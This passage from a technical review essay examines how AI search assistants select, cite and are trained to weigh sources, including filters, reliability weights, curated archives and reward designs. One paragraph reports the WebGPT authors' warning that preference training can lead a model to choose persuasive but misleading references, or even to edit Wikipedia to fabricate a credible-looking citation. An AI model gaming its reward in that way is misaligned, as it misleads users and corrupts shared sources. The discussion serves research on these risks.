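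The first of two reasons to doubt the size of this trade-off is that the fidelity judge seems to penalise simple arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-5 cited the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for the statement that about 99.4% of people infected with COVID-19 did not die. The judge labelled this fabricated because the figure isn't on the page, but it follows from the page's count of 921,000 deaths among 146.6 million infections, a death rate of 0.6%.

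Second, the researchers did not extract the sentences the same way for every provider. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they took the two sentences before each citation marker, which may include one that the citation was not meant to cover. For Anthropic, they used a field called "cited_text". In their example from Claude Haiku 4.5, about exercise after giving blood, the extracted sentence matches the cited blog almost word for word. If that field contains text copied from the page, the test compared the page with itself, and Anthropic's low failure rate means little. Seo and colleagues attribute 88% of the variance in fidelity to the provider, but some of that could come from the difference in extraction.

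The suitability results are more reliable because they don't depend on the extracted sentences. GPT-5 took 42% of its citations from official institutions and 5% from blogs and social media, compared with 13% and 32% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Suitability failures were also more common on medical, legal and financial pages (38%) than on others (21%), partly because the table sets a higher standard for those subjects.

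Depending on the model, between 71% and 96% of answers with citations had at least one citation that failed some criterion. A developer who rejected every such answer would have few left, so it would be more useful to check whether the failed citation supports something the user might act on.

### What newer models change

The studies disagree about whether GPT-5 chose better sources than GPT-4o. It scored well above GPT-4o in SourceBench but had the lower credibility rate in the audit by Vykopal and colleagues. The studies used different questions and measures, and may also have run GPT-5 differently. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-5 used its slower thinking mode in 58 of 600 conversations. In those, 85.8% of its rated sources were credible, compared with 69.8% in the rest. GPT-5 switched modes automatically, so easier questions or better-covered topics could explain part of the gap. Graders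 should still report the setting as well as the model.

Newer models also search more often. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 Chat searched on 47% of questions and GPT-5.4 on 70%, and accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.9%. Their hit rates barely differed, so the improvement didn't come from citing a larger share of official sites. The two models also belong to different product tiers, so this is an imperfect comparison of old and new.

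OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and GPT-6 Sol weighed sources very differently from GPT-5.4 in the experiment by Zhang, Jiang and Lu. The rankings in all four grading studies are therefore a poor guide to which assistant to use now. The studies' questions and scoring methods should stay useful longer, because developers can reuse them to test each new model.

### One answer, graded three ways

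Suppose a user asks whether a probiotic drink prevents colds, and the assistant replies with three statements and four citations:

1. In a trial of 400 adults, the drink cut colds by 30%. (Cites a national newspaper and a health magazine.)
2. Probiotics are safe for most healthy adults. (Cites a government health agency.)
3. The benefit is greatest in people over 65. (Cites a review in a medical journal.)

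The newspaper and the magazine both reworded the manufacturer's press release. The review is real and careful, but it doesn't report results by age.

| Cited page | Statement | Page quality (1–5) | Supports the statement? | Origin of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National newspaper | 1 | 4 | Yes | Manufacturer's press release |
| Health magazine | 1 | 4 | Yes | Manufacturer's press release |
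| Health agency | 2 | 5 | Yes | The agency's own assessment |
| Journal review | 3 | 5 | No | Published trials |

By average page quality, the answer gets 4.5 out of 5, an excellent grade. By support, three of the four citations pass and two of the three statements are grounded. By separate origins, the four citations shrink to three, and the count for each statement is more revealing:

| Statement | Average page quality | Support | Separate origins that support it |
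|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The drink cut colds by 30% | 4 | Pass | One, with a stake in the claim |
| 2. Probiotics are safe for most healthy adults | 5 | Pass | One, with no stake |
| 3. The benefit is greatest over 65 | 5 | Fail | None |

Grading page quality catches neither problem. The support check catches the invented detail about age but passes the claim that matters most to the user. Counting origins shows that this claim rests on one source, but so does the safety statement. To tell the two apart, the grader also has to record who has a stake.

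With the likelihood ratios used earlier, two separately researched reports would raise the probability that the drink prevents colds from 20% to 90%, while a manufacturer's assurance would raise it only to 27%, however many outlets repeat the assurance.

Some of these scores can also rise when the answer hasn't improved, or fall when it has. If the assistant adds a third news story based on the same press release, the share of citations that pass the support check rises from 75% to 80%, although the user has learned nothing new. Suppose the assistant instead deletes the statement about age, writes "the manufacturer reports that its drink cut colds by 30%", and cites the press release directly. Every statement now has a suitable source, because a company's press release is good evidence of what the company reports. But if the press release scores 3 for page quality, the average falls from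 4.5 to 4.

A developer could therefore use page quality only to exclude clearly unfit pages, then grade each statement for support, origins and stake. The overall grade should depend on the weakest statement the user is likely to act on, which here is the one about preventing colds.

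## Applying a source standard at the retrieval step

Grading catches a bad citation only after the model has written its answer. A developer can also apply a source standard earlier, while the system is searching and ranking pages, without retraining the model.

| Method | How it works | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| List in the prompt | The instructions name trusted domains and ask the model to prefer them | Easy to write, and the model can still use other sources | The model may not follow it |
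| Hard filter | The search tool returns only allowed domains, or leaves out blocked ones | Keeps known bad sites out | Loses good pages along with the bad |
| Reliability weight | A formula lowers the rank of pages from weaker sources | A weak source can still appear if nothing else fits | Every source needs a correct label and a number |
| Curated collection | The model searches only documents that people have vetted | Every source has passed a check | Covers fewer questions and goes out of date |

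### An archive against the open web

The University of Iceland runs Evrópuvefur, a government-funded but editorially independent website that answers questions about the European Union. In 2026 it was preparing to relaunch the site with AI-generated answers before a referendum, scheduled for 29 August, on whether Iceland should resume talks about joining the EU. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of two versions of the system before the launch.

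A language model wrote 287 questions based on the public debate, and Google's Gemini answered each one twice. In one mode, it could use only the site's archive of about 670 relevant articles, which experts wrote between 2011 and 2013. In the other, it searched the open web, with instructions to prefer a list of trusted domains and avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

Five experts, all social science students with a background in European affairs, produced 551 evaluations of 449 answers. They judged each answer on seven yes-or-no criteria and separately flagged any cited source they considered unfit.

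| Measure | Archive | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answers reviewed | 262 | 187 |
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits | 52.4% | 67.3% |
| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |

The flag rates are not directly comparable, because the experts could flag archive articles only as outdated and web pages only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They chose "untrustworthy" for 87 of the 110 web flags. The 35% is also a share of answers, not of citations. The experts flagged about 10% of the 1,088 citations in the reviewed web answers. Most flags were one person's opinion, and only six answers had flags from two experts.

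The archive often lacked an answer, but the model rarely guessed. In 87% of the archive answers that failed to address the question, the model stated that the material was insufficient. For a public service, that is a much better failure than confidently inventing an answer. The test was also hard for the archive because the questions came from the 2026 debate and nobody had updated the articles since 2013.

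Weak sources were hard to spot from the answers alone. Web answers with a flagged source addressed the question about as often as the others (90% and 93%), and the experts found no significant difference in how well they read. But the experts considered fewer of them publishable (47% compared with 81%), so they caught part of the problem when making an overall editorial judgement.

In 77 written comments on web sources, the experts' most common objections were that the source was partisan (17 comments), that it was an opinion piece (16), and that the answer should have cited the primary source (15). Whether a source is acceptable can also depend on how the answer uses it, which a list of approved domains doesn't reflect. One expert flagged a page when an answer used it as evidence for facts, but accepted the same page when the answer described what people were saying in the debate.

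### What the list in the prompt changed

The web answers included all these flagged sources even though the prompt had a list of trusted domains. To measure the list's effect, the researchers ran the 287 questions twice more, once with the prompt's section on choosing sources and once without it. Listed domains made up 21% of the 1,183 citations with the section and 12% of the 1,330 without it.

This measures compliance with the list rather than trustworthiness, because the experts didn't review these citations and the list may omit good sources. The list included Reuters, Politico and an Irish fishing magazine but omitted RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source, so citing RÚV counted as a failure to follow the list.

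Einarsson and colleagues find it striking that the original web answers never cited RÚV. RÚV's omission from the list may have contributed but can't fully explain this, because it received 50 citations in each of the later runs, with and without the list. Those runs came a few days after the original and collected citations in a structured format instead of free text. Apparently even small changes like these can alter which sources a system cites, so a developer should check the sources again after changing the output format.

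A prompt probably has a weak effect because the search engine picks the candidate pages before the model can apply the list. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that search engines built for AI agents typically return fewer than 30 results per query, often concentrated in a few domains that differ between platforms. If none of those domains is on the list, the model has to search again or use a source that isn't on it. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added an unreliable page to real search results and found that reminding models about such pages also gave limited protection.

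A prompt can still express conditions that a list of domains can't. The Icelandic prompt prohibited using political parties' websites as evidence for facts but allowed citing them for the parties' own positions. Wikipedia's editors apply much the same rule.

### Filters on domains

A hard filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions. OpenAI's *Web search*, the developer guide with the list of allowed medical sites described earlier, explains that a listed domain also covers its subdomains. Anthropic accepts an allowlist or a blocklist in a request, but not both, and an entry can include a path such as "example.com/blog".

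Paths matter because one site can publish very different kinds of material. The Icelandic news portal Vísir received eight flags, and all those for untrustworthiness were on opinion pieces by members of the public. A developer could block the opinion section and keep the news if the opinion section has its own path.

Filters can also remove more than the developer intended. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia written by a language model. Its table of source scores includes Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, but the system never uses Google Scholar because the developers blocked google.com and the block extends to every subdomain.

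A filter may also let through pages it should block. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. This is a single report about one model, but such failures are easy to check for because OpenAI's tool can return every URL it consulted.

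Blocklists work for known unreliable sites but can't keep up with new ones, because anyone can register another. Dong and colleagues found that 4.3% of top-ranked results for a large sample of realistic queries came from content farms or similar sites. An allowlist excludes all such sites, but it also excludes every good site that its author didn't think of.

OpenAI's filter also accepts only 100 domains, far fewer than Wikipedia's list of rated sources covers. An allowlist therefore works best on a narrow subject with a few well-known authorities, such as the rules for a government benefit.

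### Weighting the ranking

A reliability weight is a compromise between leaving the ranking alone and removing sources from it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use this formula:

score = similarity × reliability prior

Similarity measures how closely a page's text matches the query, with 1 as a perfect match. The reliability prior is a number that the developer assigns to each type of source before seeing the page. They chose these values by hand for health questions:

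| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose someone asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. A blog post matches the query with a similarity of 0.80 and a government health agency's page with 0.60, so the blog post ranks first by similarity alone. Multiplying each similarity by a reliability weight for its source gives the blog post 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the agency's page 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the agency's page moves ahead.

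The same calculation can exclude the only useful page. Suppose someone asks why a particular insulin pump beeps after its latest update, and only one page, a pump user's blog, explains it. Its similarity is 0.85, so it scores 0.425. Five government pages about insulin pumps in general each have a similarity of 0.50 and score 0.45. If the system passes only the top five pages to the model, the blog is not among them.

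With these priors, a blog must be 1.8 times as similar to the query as a government page to outrank it. In many collections, similarities fall within a narrow range. If all the candidates score between 0.60 and 0.80, no blog can outrank a government page, and the weight amounts to a filter. A developer could reduce this risk by first discarding pages that don't answer the question and applying the weight only to the rest.

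Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula with 10 queries on 120 health documents, including 10 misleading ones they wrote themselves. Precision at five, the share of the top five documents that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, or from an average of 2.4 relevant documents to 3.6.

That result is weak evidence of whether the weight keeps bad information out, because the researchers defined relevance by topic, and a document can be on topic and false. The misleading documents' share of the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28. It dropped for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. With 10 queries, these differences could easily be due to chance.

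The test also relied on labels that identified weak sources. All 10 misleading documents were labeled "AI-generated" or "user-generated", which gave them low priors. When the researchers gave misleading documents better labels, the weight suppressed them less. Content farms on the open web are unlikely to label their own pages as weak sources. The method also reranks only the 15 most similar documents, so it can't promote a good page that ranks sixteenth.

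A prior based on the type of source also doesn't account for the specific claim. A patient's blog gets 0.50 even for claims about the patient's own experience, for which it may be the best source. For medical questions, *META-RAG* (2025) instead ranks the evidence itself by how reliable it is, how much it conflicts with other evidence and how well it extrapolates.

Developers can also estimate the weights instead of choosing them. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025), user feedback updates each source's score, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls how much reliability affects the ranking. How well this works depends on how well users can recognise wrong answers.

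Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, compare sources with one another. Their system asks each source the same set of test questions and gives every source an equal vote on the answers. It then calculates:

estimated reliability = answers that match the winning answer / questions the source answered

Sources with higher reliability get more weight in the next round of voting, and the system repeats the process until the weights stop changing. The method needs no human fact-checker, and it did well in tests on sources that researchers had built with known reliability. But it depends on the sources getting their information independently. If three of five sites reprint the same news agency's stories, they win every vote and each gets a reliability of 100%, even if the agency is wrong a fifth of the time. The other two sites,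 which do their own reporting, lose weight whenever they correct the agency's errors.

### Curated evidence and PolitiFact's verdicts

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) appears to make a strong case for curated collections. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already judged. The models had to reproduce PolitiFact's verdict on a six-level scale from "True" to "Pants on fire", working from memory, with web search, with summaries of PolitiFact's articles, or with both search and summaries.

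The table gives macro-F1 scores for the four models that the researchers tested in all these ways. For the two GPT models, the search columns give scores for separate versions built for search.

| Model | Memory only | Search | Six summaries | Search and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
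| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Search helped the GPT models a great deal but did not help the Gemini models, which almost never cited a page. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did little better than comparable standard models. Those that improved gained 0.06 on average, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower. Across all the models and settings, the summaries raised scores by an average of 233%, a figure that is large partly because the starting scores were so low.

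Each summary also ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the system retrieved the summary for the exact claim in about 97% of cases. For most claims, the model only had to pick out the right summary and copy its label. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models are limited mainly by access to the right information, not by how they reason about it. The experiment can't establish this, because a model that copies a verdict hardly needs to reason about the evidence.

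Web search allowed a similar shortcut. With search alone, GPT-4o mini linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 44% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 46%. The share of answers that drew on PolitiFact's article may be higher, since a model can read an article without linking to it.

Other researchers have noticed this problem in fact-checking tests. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) warns that evidence collected from PolitiFact can give away the label. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, removed material from fact-checking sites and then compared evidence from before each claim with evidence from any date. On one set of claims, allowing later evidence raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.4%. They attribute about half of that gain to hindsight and the rest to many claims having little or no dated evidence from before they appeared. On a second set, where few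 pages were newer than the claims, allowing later evidence made almost no difference.

The PolitiFact study is therefore good evidence that a collection of fact-checks helps with claims that somebody has already checked, which is useful because false claims often come back. The study doesn't show how well a model would judge a new claim from curated evidence. To test that, researchers could remove the verdicts and the matching articles, and keep only documents that existed when the claim appeared.

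The study also suggests a limit to filtering by domain. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, a summary from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible. A credibility filter would have removed almost nothing, yet GPT-4o mini scored only 0.57 with search. The model needed pages that settled the claim, and a respected newspaper may not have published one.

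These models date from mid-2024 to early 2025, and OpenAI shut down both GPT search versions in July 2026, so the scores don't describe current assistants. When the right summary was missing, the models rarely chose "Not enough information", although their instructions told them to. The model in the Icelandic study usually followed a similar instruction. Developers can't assume either behaviour, so it is still worth testing new models for this weakness.

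The choice of sources affects how often the collection lacks an answer. *Guide-RAG* (2025), which describes a system for questions about long COVID, found that clinical guidelines combined with systematic reviews covered more than guidelines alone, without the noise of a large unfiltered database. This approach suits medicine because specialists already produce such reviews. For a referendum campaign, somebody would have to write and update articles for the collection.

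### Who chooses the sources

Einarsson and colleagues are wary of restricting a public service to approved sources, although this is the most obvious response to their results. They accept that it would improve reliability, but it would also give editorial power to whoever maintains the list. This is especially serious before a referendum, when a government-funded service might exclude the outlets that oppose one side. Their experts could have had political leanings, and the most heavily flagged outlets included a broadcaster that openly opposes EU membership.

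Giving blogs a reliability weight of 0.50 and government pages 0.90 is also an editorial decision, and readers are less likely to notice it than a published list.

The researchers discuss several alternatives. The service could show readers its sources and explain why it used them. Independent experts could label sources, so that the institution answering the question doesn't also decide whom to trust. Users could choose which domains the system may search, though the researchers note that few mainstream systems allow this.

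ChatGPT's deep research mode lets users limit a research task to sites they name, or give those sites more weight while it searches the rest of the web, according to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*. This leaves the choice of sources to the user, but Levy's worry about the trust people start with applies, because someone who trusts the wrong sites will get a well-cited report that supports what they already believe. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody in their study tested whether any of these measures helps users.

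Their most practical suggestion for Evrópuvefur is to let the web search also use the site's own archive, because experts noticed several web answers that cited a weaker page when a good archive article was available. They also propose a separate model that would check each cited page against explicit criteria before the reader sees the answer. The model could judge each page against the statement that cites it. Web answers cited about six pages on average, so this would add little work.

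## Training models to weigh sources

A developer can also train a model to handle sources better, either by giving it good examples to imitate or by rewarding good behaviour. Unlike prompts, filters and ranking formulas, training changes the model itself.

### Two early attempts

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to research its answers on the web. The model used a text-only browser to search Bing, follow links and quote passages. It first learned to imitate about 6,000 sessions in which people researched questions, mostly from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on most of these comparisons.

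The instructions asked contractors to rate how trustworthy each answer's references were and to mark how well the references supported each claim. Training used only the final verdict on which answer was better, so little of this information reached the model. For most of the project, contractors could skip the trustworthiness ratings 90% of the time. The researchers tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings too, but this didn't make it significantly better at predicting the final verdict.

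The best version generated 64 answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward-model score. People preferred its answers to those of the human researchers 56% of the time. On a set of questions designed around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, a higher share than for GPT-3 without the browser. But it still sometimes quoted very unreliable sources. For example, its answer to a question about dreams and wishes was that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought".

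Nakano and colleagues noted that their method encourages a model to choose references that graders will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In a more extreme case, they wrote, a model that could fill in web forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference, and training would reinforce this behavior if it worked. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because it could only search and follow links, but that reasoning doesn't apply to agents that can fill in forms.

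In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) labelled each retrieved document as high, medium or low in credibility and trained models to use the labels, a method they call credibility-aware generation. In the roughly 15,000 training examples, the label reflected only how well the document matched the question. GPT-3.5 received the documents, their labels and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that the smaller models learned to imitate.

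In the tests, the label could also depend on the document's age and source:

credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and (source reliability)

If a page's label is the lower of its relevance and reliability scores, a highly relevant page from an unreliable source still gets a low label. Adding up points on a rubric could let high relevance make up for low reliability.

The table shows how often Meta's LLaMA-2-7B answered correctly when it received the labels. In the second test, three quarters of the articles were fake.

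| Training | Questions about changing facts | News questions with fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.6% | 21.3% |
| Same questions, without labels or explanations | 58.9% | 38.3% |
| Credibility-aware training | 82.6% | 44.2% |

Credibility-aware training helped a great deal when facts had changed. On the fake news test, most of the improvement came from ordinary training on the same questions. That test was also easier than real life, because the researchers knew which articles were fake and labeled their sources as unreliable. The models learned to follow credibility labels that someone else had to assign.

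### What a reward for correct answers misses

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labelled documents, but if the reward depends only on correctness, a model gets the same reward for a right answer whether it used a regulatory filing or a stock-tip blog, as the PayPal example in the first section showed. Such a reward can discourage bad sources only when they lead to wrong answers.

*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with four answers to one question, all of which correctly give "1945". The first cites two pages with separate origins, and the second cites three pages with the same origin. The third leaves out a page that contradicts it, and the fourth cites a contradicting page as support. A reward for correctness gives all four a score of 1.

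A model can also learn nothing from a question if all its attempts fail. Every reward is then 0, so no attempt scores above the average, even if one found most of the evidence. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewarding the model for finding passages that answer parts of the question. In one example, the model had to name the dynasty of the father of the king who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174. It found pages identifying the king as Naratheinkha and giving the dynasty of another king, Narathu, but not the page identifying Narathu as Naratheinkha's father. It had covered two of the three parts, so it earned two thirds of the possible credit. Giving this credit to the searches that found the passages raised the average answer score from 51.3 to 54.3 out of 100.

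*Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a search if the documents it finds raise the probability the model gives to the correct answer. This increased the share of exactly correct answers by 1.0 percentage point for a smaller model and 4.8 points for a larger one.

Neither method teaches a model to prefer good publishers. The second method could score a content farm's copy of the right answer as highly as the original report. Both teams also trained their models on Wikipedia passages, so all the passages came from one publisher.

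Another risk is that a model learns to retrieve evidence but then ignore it and guess from memory. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that rewarding only the final answer leads to this, so it makes the reward depend on whether the answer is faithful to the evidence.

Several other rewards aim to improve groundedness. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) combines rewards for correct answers, for citations that support them, and for declining to answer when the documents are insufficient. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) adds a reward for well-cited reasoning only when the final answer is correct. *SOAR* (2026) rewards the model when the source it says it used matches the evidence it actually used. All of these could still give full marks to a correct answer that accurately cites the stock-tip blog.

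### Cross-Source Evidence Grounding

Zhao and colleagues, who include researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, designed a reward for how an answer uses several sources together. They first examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao, all of which the company's own checker had marked correct. Of these, 85 (33.2%) cited several pages that all had the same origin. Another 32 ignored a conflict between sources, 23 had no valid citation and four relied on a single source. These rates come from one mainly Chinese-language service and may differ elsewhere.

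The Cross-Source Evidence Grounding method uses a six-layer decision tree. A model judge reads the question, the retrieved documents and the answer with its citations, then works through the layers and stops at the first failure.

| Layer | What the answer must do | Label if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Citation | Cite a retrieved document on the right subject for its main claim | 1 |
| 2. Several sources | Cite at least two documents that support the claim | 2 |
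| 3. Separate origin | Draw that support from at least two origins | 3 |
| 4. Conflict | Acknowledge any serious contradiction among the retrieved documents | 4 |
| 5. Consensus (if the sources agree) | Avoid overstating or understating what they say | 5 |
| 5. Attribution (if they conflict) | Say which source takes which position | 5 |
| 6. Adjudication (only if they conflict) | Weigh authority, date and type of evidence, or explain why it can't decide | 6 |

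An answer that passes every layer that applies gets a 7. The reward puts the label on a scale from 0 to 1:

reward = (label − 1) / 6

Suppose a user asks whether a drug has approval for treating early-stage disease, and the search returns six pages:

- the regulator's approval letter, dated June
- a July newspaper report in which two hospitals describe treating early-stage patients under the approval
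- two July trade-magazine articles based on the manufacturer's press release
- a March newspaper report and an April health blog, researched separately, which both say that the drug doesn't have approval

The model answers that the drug is approved, citing the letter and the July newspaper report. It adds that the March report and the April blog contradict this, but that the letter is newer and more authoritative.

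This answer passes the first layer because its main claim cites relevant pages. It passes the second and third because two pages support the claim, and the hospitals' accounts have a different origin from the letter. It passes the fourth because it states that the retrieved pages conflict, and it then moves to the branch for conflicts. It passes the fifth layer by naming the sources on each side and the sixth by giving good reasons for its choice. The label is 7 and the reward is 1.

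Other answers based on the same six pages would earn less:

| Answer | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Says the drug has approval, with no citation | 1 | 0 |
| Says it has approval, citing only the regulator's letter | 2 | 0.17 |
| Says it has approval, citing only the two trade magazines | 3 | 0.33 |
| Cites the letter and the July report but ignores the older pages | 4 | 0.50 |
| Cites the same two pages but adds only that "some sources disagree" | 5 | 0.67 |
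| Names the sources on both sides, but sides with the March report and the blog | 6 | 0.83 |

The bottom answer is wrong but earns 0.83, while a correct answer that cites only the regulator's letter earns 0.17, even though the letter settles the matter. The label records how far an answer gets through the tree, which is a poor measure of how serious its fault is. Wikipedia's editors require several sources for exceptional claims, but the tree requires them for every claim. A developer could fix this by letting an answer skip the second and third layers when it cites the body that made the decision.

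### Building a judge cheap enough for training

Real answers rarely reach the deeper layers, and only two of the 256 Yuanbao answers failed at the sixth, so Zhao and colleagues had to construct examples. They started from real questions and search results, added documents where they needed a conflict or a second origin, and rewrote the answers to fail at a chosen layer. Three AI models from other companies checked the examples, and human experts decided which to keep. Of the 1,856 examples, they used 1,160 as the test set.

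In an early version, a simple rule based on date format, clean text and length identified 90.5% of the added documents with no false alarms. A judge could therefore have learned to get the answer by spotting these documents instead of judging the evidence. The researchers then matched the added documents to the real ones in style, and the rule no longer identified any.

The main judge is a small model, Qwen3-4B. Before training, it labelled 38.3% of the test examples correctly. Training it to imitate a larger model's judgements raised this to 54.7%, and reinforcement learning on the correct verdicts then raised it to 83.9%. The best model tested, GLM-5.3-Flash, reached 86.6%, but it has 80 times as many parameters and wrote more than six times as much text per judgement. These differences in size and output length matter because one training run called the judge roughly 300,000 times.

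The 83.9% may overstate how well the judge would do on ordinary answers. Experts removed 332 examples because they disagreed with the AI models' verdicts, and these were probably among the hardest to judge. They also removed 226 very easy examples, which would tend to lower the figure.

### What the reward changed

Zhao and colleagues used the small judge to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from already retrieved documents. The reward didn't depend on whether an answer was true. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then used the same decision tree to label the model's answers to 512 questions. The mean label rose from 2.83 before training to 4.19 after.

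| Label | Answers before training | Answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No valid citation | 186 | 20 |
| 2. Single source | 42 | 4 |
| 3. One origin | 123 | 172 |
| 4. Missed conflict | 63 | 110 |
| 5. Poor summary or attribution | 53 | 123 |
| 6. Poor adjudication | 20 | 33 |
| 7. Passed every layer | 25 | 50 |

Much of this improvement came from the easiest skill, citing a relevant page at all. Among answers that passed this first layer, the mean label rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If the model had only learned to pass that layer more often, the overall mean would have reached about 3.77, a rise equal to roughly two thirds of the total increase.

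The number of answers that relied on a single origin rose from 123 to 172 after training because far more answers reached the third layer. The share of those answers that failed there fell from 43% to 35%. The model therefore seems to have improved at using separate origins, but by much less than the mean label suggests.

Zhao and colleagues note that a higher label doesn't mean an answer is more likely to be true, and they recommend using the tree alongside a check for correctness. For example, if a search about PayPal returned nothing newer than two separately reported articles from 2025 that named Alex Chriss as chief executive, a reply based on them could get a 7 and still be out of date.

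The model also couldn't learn to search better, because the documents were fixed. Lin and colleagues describe three things that training can improve: deciding when to search, wording the query and using the results. This experiment trained only the third. The model could learn to cite a page with a separate origin only if one was already in the results.

This limitation matters most for questions whose supporting pages all have the same origin. A truthful answer to such a question can't get a label above 3 or a reward above 0.33. A higher label means the judge made a mistake, perhaps because the model had learned to present copies as independent confirmation. Zhao and colleagues therefore planned to examine these questions separately, but they don't report the result, so it is unknown how many of the 316 answers labeled 4 or higher were to such questions.

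Even rare mistakes by the judge could affect training. The model writes eight answers to each question. Suppose all eight rely on one press release, and the judge correctly gives seven of them a 3 but mistakenly gives the other a 4. By the formula in the first section, the misjudged answer has an advantage of +2.6 and the others have −0.4, so training strongly reinforces whatever in that answer caused the mistake. The advantage would be the same if the judge had given that answer a 7, because the formula divides by the spread of the rewards.

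In this situation, an answer gets a 3 whether or not it discloses that every report comes from the manufacturer's press release. A developer could give extra credit for the disclosure, since the user needs to know this and the model can't find more pages.

### Rewards for the quality of the source

The tree considers a source's authority only at the sixth layer, and only when sources conflict. An answer can therefore get full marks if its sources are two anonymous blogs that researched a claim separately and agree. The judge's original instructions for that layer also covered the quality of sources that agree, but the final tree doesn't use that part.

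Kondapalli, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *SLMs as Multi-Agent Routers*, include source credibility in a reward directly. They trained a small model to choose which specialised search tool should handle a question. Part of its reward depends on the content that the tool returns:

content score = α × relevance + (1 − α) × trust

A model judge scores each page for relevance and for trust, meaning the credibility of the source. The developer chooses α, the weight given to relevance, and trust gets the remaining weight. If α is 0.7, a page with perfect relevance and a trust score of 0.2 gets 0.76, while a page with relevance of 0.6 and trust of 0.9 gets 0.69. A relevant but untrustworthy page can therefore rank above a more trustworthy one. Using the lower of the two scores instead would prevent this.

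The trained model returned better-ranked results than two larger models that chose tools from the question alone. The main measure was relevance, so this doesn't establish whether its sources were more credible. Most of the paper's authors work at Valyu AI, which gives them a commercial interest in specialised search tools.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, instead reward a model for using the good evidence in a mixed set of results. An answer earns +1 if it is correct and complete and doesn't adopt any of the misleading text that the researchers planted. It gets −1 if it adopts such text or if the model doesn't search, and 0 for any other failure. On 325 test questions, the share of fully successful answers rose from 22.5% to 26.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected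 for multiple comparisons.

Before training, the model answered 276 of the 325 questions correctly, but 203 of those answers also contained misleading text. A reward based only on correctness would have been the same for all 276. The count of 203 may be somewhat too high, because the check also covered the model's reasoning, where a model can mention a false statement to reject it.

*CrEst* (Adila, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) infers documents' credibility from their agreement with one another while the model is answering. This requires no human labels, but copied documents can skew the results, as they can with the voting method in the previous section. A developer using agreement as a training reward would first have to group the documents by origin, or training could strengthen models' existing tendency to favour repeated claims.

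### Professional rules that have a reward, and those that don't

These rewards cover some of the three professions' rules well and others hardly at all.

| Rule | Closest reward | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: the source directly supports the statement | Rewards for citations that support the answer | Whether the source deserves belief |
| Wikipedia: copies count once | Third layer of the tree | Credit for admitting that only one origin exists |
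| Wikipedia: the source has a reputation for fact-checking | Trust score of Kondapalli and colleagues | Which record or procedures justify the score |
| Wikipedia: the source has no stake in the subject | None | The whole rule |
| Fact-checkers: find out who is behind a site | None | The whole rule |
| Fact-checkers: look for better coverage | Rewards for searches that find useful passages | Whether the new source is better |
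| Librarians: the information is current enough | Sixth layer, if sources conflict | Pages that are all out of date |
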